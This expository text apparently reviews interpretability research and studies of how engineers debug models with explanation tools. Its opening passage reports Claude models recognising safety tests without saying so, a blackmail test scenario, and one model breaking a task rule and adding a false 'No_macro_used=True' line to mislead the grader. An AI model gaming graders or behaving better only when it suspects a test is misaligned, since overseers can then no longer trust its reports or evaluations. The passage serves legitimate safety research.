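Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a safety test is weak evidence if the model suspects that the situation isn't real, and a model may not mention its suspicion. In one test, Claude discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which Claude could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

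To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts. Another language model then marked a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations with users.

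Nobody can check these percentages against the truth, because there is no independent record of what a model believes. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader classifies descriptions correctly, but the descriptions could still be wrong.

The team tested the measure indirectly by changing conditions that should affect a model's suspicion. Signs of awareness were more common in tests than in real use. They increased when the team added a direction for being tested to the model's activations, and decreased when the team subtracted it. In 11 tests, they stayed the same or became rarer after the team made the prompts more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab.

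These results fit real evaluation awareness, but they also have a simpler explanation. The model's activations may reflect a prompt's resemblance to an exam question without the model drawing any conclusion from it. A person reading the prompts would also find the original versions more like a test. Adding the direction for being tested changes the activations that the NLA reads, so it is unsurprising that the descriptions change too.

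Ordinary programming sessions are a fairer comparison for the coding test than conversations of all kinds. The NLA's output showed signs of awareness in 2 of 50 sessions by Anthropic's own staff, and in both the user was in fact designing a test. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so it may not be far below the 16% in the destructive-coding test.

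The blackmail test gives a rare chance to check the measure, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA's descriptions showed signs of awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did. Even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the descriptions often didn't mention it. In February, Anthropic had used the same 50-token rule on the same test and reported "very high rates" of unspoken awareness. The percentages therefore seem to depend heavily on details of the tool and the grading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using them only to compare tests or conditions.

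They also describe a case in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". NLA descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead the grader. Anyone who read the program could see the cheating without the NLA. The NLA added a claim about the model's motive, which is harder to verify. Karvonen and colleagues note that auditors suspect evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders before they start, so in these cases the tools support a hypothesis that auditors already had.

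Changing a model's activations can provide stronger evidence about whether its awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic suppressed four directions related to testing or fiction in Opus 4.6 and compared the results with those for random directions. One of the four separates being tested from having a conversation. Suppressing it made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misbehaviour in automated audits, mainly its cooperation with harmful requests. The other three had much smaller effects. In the blackmail test and two similar ones, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed. The increase in the audits may mean that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. It may also mean that suspicion is part of how the model recognises harmful requests, in which case suppressing it would weaken the model's judgement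 in real conversations too.

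## What practitioners report and how rarely debugging is tested

Companies publish little about their debugging, so several researchers have asked engineers about it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation methods. Most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped explanations would help. The other 30 or so described how organisations were already using explanations. They came from about 20 organisations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI.

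In this second group, the main users were the engineers who built the models. They used explanations to debug a model or to check before release that it relied on sensible features. Organisations seldom showed explanations to the people affected by a model's decisions. Bhatt and colleagues call the imbalance overwhelming but give no totals, only a list of eight selected uses. Five of those were for engineers, one each for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none for the people affected.

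The study does not report how many bugs were found. Its list includes how each organisation judged its explanations. The criteria were all mathematical, such as whether the scores added up to the prediction, and none considered the bugs a method had helped people find.

One case comes close to finding a real bug. An anonymous company that detects drivers' facial expressions had trained one model to recognise smiles and another to recognise raised cheeks, using the same videos with different labels. Heat maps showed that the cheek model relied mainly on the mouth, presumably because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The paper does not mention whether anyone tested the model on raised cheeks without a smile, or whether its mistakes had already revealed the problem. The company also found heat maps useful for studying false alarms in very small datasets, but could not do the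 same for 100 million video frames. It considered clustering the maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with their horse images, but people would still have had to label the clusters.

Other methods disappointed their users. An insurance company tried using influence functions to find the past drivers who had most affected a customer's predicted risk. The computation was too slow, and the top results were often outliers that ranked high for every customer. Another organisation found that LIME's explanations often contradicted human intuition, while those based on Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, did not.

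Organisations generally treated the judgement of subject experts as the standard for a correct explanation. This is risky for debugging, because a correct explanation of a faulty model should look wrong to an expert. An engineer who sees a pneumonia model's heat map highlight the corner of an X-ray may blame the explanation method rather than the model, and switch to a method whose heat maps look more reasonable.

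### When explanations disagree

Engineers often have to choose between explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They typically looked at the five to ten features with the highest scores, so the team measured disagreement on those. Its simplest measure is

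feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

If two methods each list five reasons for refusing a loan and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 3/5 = 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a reason only if it has the same position on both lists.

The team compared six methods on several kinds of models. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large segments of the image in nearly the same order (correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels in unrelated orders (correlation 0.001).

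In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for a model that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they could choose which to rely on or answer that it depended. They chose the study's version of SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. A third of their reasons were about the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was, rather than the explanation itself. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. One participant suggested a possible bug, that the data might be biased, after noticing that the gradient method, the least popular one, had picked out only age and race.

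Krishna and colleagues report how 14 participants resolved disagreements between explanations that they had met in their own jobs. Seven used a personal rule of thumb and five had no way to resolve them, together 86% of responses. The other two proposed measuring how faithfully each explanation described the model. Such a small group can't show how common these habits are. But an engineer who picks an explanation by reputation may spend days on the wrong feature, when a counterfactual experiment would test both explanations.

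Better methods may not remove the problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. They think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because each answers a slightly different question.

### How developers search for faults

Asking engineers to work through a concrete case can reveal more than asking about their habits. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, gave 18 practitioners a scenario in which an intern had built a model to tell blind people which room they were in. They saw example images, the model's predictions and a table of its mistakes, and described aloud how they would decide whether to release the model. All 18 had worked in industry or public organisations for at least three years, though four had little experience with images.

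The researchers built several faults into the scenario. The intern's training pictures came from the web and were bright and professional, while blind users would take ordinary photographs at home. Certain objects also appeared only in certain rooms, such as televisions in living rooms.

Most practitioners started with the model's mistakes. Three quarters of those with moderate or high experience did not mention looking for hidden faults until the interviewer raised the subject. One said that once a model reached 99.9% accuracy, "I don't look at the saliency maps anymore". Someone working this way would miss the horse tag, because it helped the model get the right answers.

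Interview participants mentioned using almost no explanations other than saliency maps. Some used them to look for faults in the training data. Experienced participants also used the general shape of the maps to judge whether a model had learned anything useful, checked a few maps before release, or showed them to clients. When the interviewers presented less familiar methods, only half of the more experienced participants could think of a use for them.

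Only three of the 18 tested a suspected cause directly, for example by masking part of an image. The others usually changed the data or the model, retrained, and checked whether the results improved. If accuracy rises after an engineer adds more pictures of kitchens, she may credit the heat map that led her to add them, but the extra pictures might have helped regardless of what the map showed.

### Satisfaction and success

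Newer surveys measure satisfaction with explanation methods more often than whether the methods work. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked on explanations for language models and similar systems, ten of them in industry according to the paper's table. They asked about goals, methods, satisfaction and difficulties. About 73% were dissatisfied with the methods they used, and a common complaint was that they could not tell whether an explanation was any good. People who can't judge an explanation's quality would probably also struggle to report how often it led them to a real fault.

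Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, compared participants' opinions with their results. He gave 21 people, two thirds of them computer science students, a model that predicted Californian house prices and asked them to check it with LIME and SHAP. In one version of the data, he altered the incomes for a quarter of the expensive areas and swapped the column names for longitude and number of households. The explanations then showed latitude as very important and longitude as hardly important, which makes little sense for a location.

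Participants liked the tools and were confident that they understood the model, but only two detected a planted fault with SHAP and only one with LIME. Weber suspects that experienced users mostly use such tools to confirm what they already believe. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't establish whether the tools helped or hindered, but it shows that people can like a tool and still have almost no success with it, as the data scientists did in the census study by Kaur and colleagues.

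Explanations may themselves cause practitioners' favourable opinion of them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) analysed 3,735 interactions between people and AI models, using eight versions of the Shapley method. The explanations did not improve analysts' performance but consistently made them more confident. An engineer who feels more certain after reading an explanation will probably report that it helped.

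Memory adds to the problem because engineers are more likely to remember the time a heat map exposed a watermark than the many times they looked at maps and learned nothing. They also have no record of what they would have found by reading the training data instead. Krishna's team interviewed only regular users, which probably favours the methods because it leaves out anyone who had given up on them.

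Continued use is still some evidence of value, since engineers have little reason to keep a tool that wastes their time. According to the review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), practitioners have adopted explanation software more actively since 2023 and increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to their own needs. But people also use explanations to satisfy auditors, clients or managers. One scientist told Bhatt's team that senior managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explanations.

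### How researchers evaluate explanation methods

The research literature might be expected to supply the missing results, but few papers test explanations on people. Two reviews counted how many do, and arrived at very different figures:

| | Conference review (2022) | Database count (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 12 major computer science conferences | Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints |
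| Period | 2014 to 2020 | About a decade |
| Papers in the total | 312 that introduced an explanation method | 18,254 with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract |
| How reviewers found tests with people | Read the main text of every paper | Searched titles and abstracts, then reviewed 253 papers |
| Share that tested with people | 22% | 0.7% |

The conference review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), found that a third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that looked convincing and that the researchers might have picked for that reason. This share fell over the years. Overall, 58% of the papers included some quantitative test. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the subject, or about 5% of all the papers.

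The database count comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). Of the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts suggested a test with people, 16 were off topic, 109 contained no such test, and 128 contained one. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers counted.

That figure is a minimum, and probably far too low. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" directly before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not among the second set of words, so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", the usual name for such an experiment. Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. If 5% of them had tested explanations on people, the total would be about 1,030 papers, or 5.6%. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may be imprecise, but note that even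 a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%.

The database count also includes any paper that mentions explainable AI, and many of these may apply an existing method without proposing a new one. The 22% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often researchers test a new method on people, at least for papers at leading conferences up to 2020.

Neither count measures debugging. In many of the 128 papers, participants were asked only whether an explanation seemed clear or which of two they preferred, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part. Nauta and colleagues deliberately left out analyses that use explanations to investigate a model, for example to check it for bias, because they were studying the quality of explanations. Finding a bug with an explanation would therefore not have counted as an evaluation, and a paper could count as well evaluated even if nobody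 had looked for one. Balayn's team looked specifically at the claim that explanations help with debugging and found that almost no work had rigorously verified it.

### What a company could record

The interviews show that engineers use explanations for debugging, but they don't provide even a rough success rate. Companies could produce one from their own work, but current proposals for monitoring explanations measure other things. *TRACE* (2026), for example, proposes that companies track the percentage of a system's decisions they can explain to a required standard, and whether that percentage changes over time. It could reach 100% even if no explanation had ever exposed a fault.

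A useful log would cover every investigation, including those that found nothing:

| What engineers would record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| What first raised suspicion | Whether an explanation, a test or a complaint exposed the fault |
| Their best guesses before opening an explanation | Whether the explanation suggested anything new |
| Every explanation they consulted | How many attempts lie behind each success |
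| The experiment that confirmed or ruled out the cause | How often explanations led people astray |
| Hours spent and the result of the repair | Whether the method saved time |

Engineers would have to write down their guesses in advance, because almost any cause seems obvious once it is known. When a fault came to light another way, they could also check whether it had been visible in the explanations they examined before release. The company could then count misses on real bugs.

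Even a complete log would not show what engineers would have found without the tool. To estimate this, a company could randomly assign new faults to engineers with or without explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group received 100 faults and found the cause within a day for 60 with explanations and 52 without. The difference would be 8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to +22, so the tool might still be useless or harmful. The company would need about 600 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points. Few companies investigate that many in a year, but several could keep logs in the same format and combine their results.
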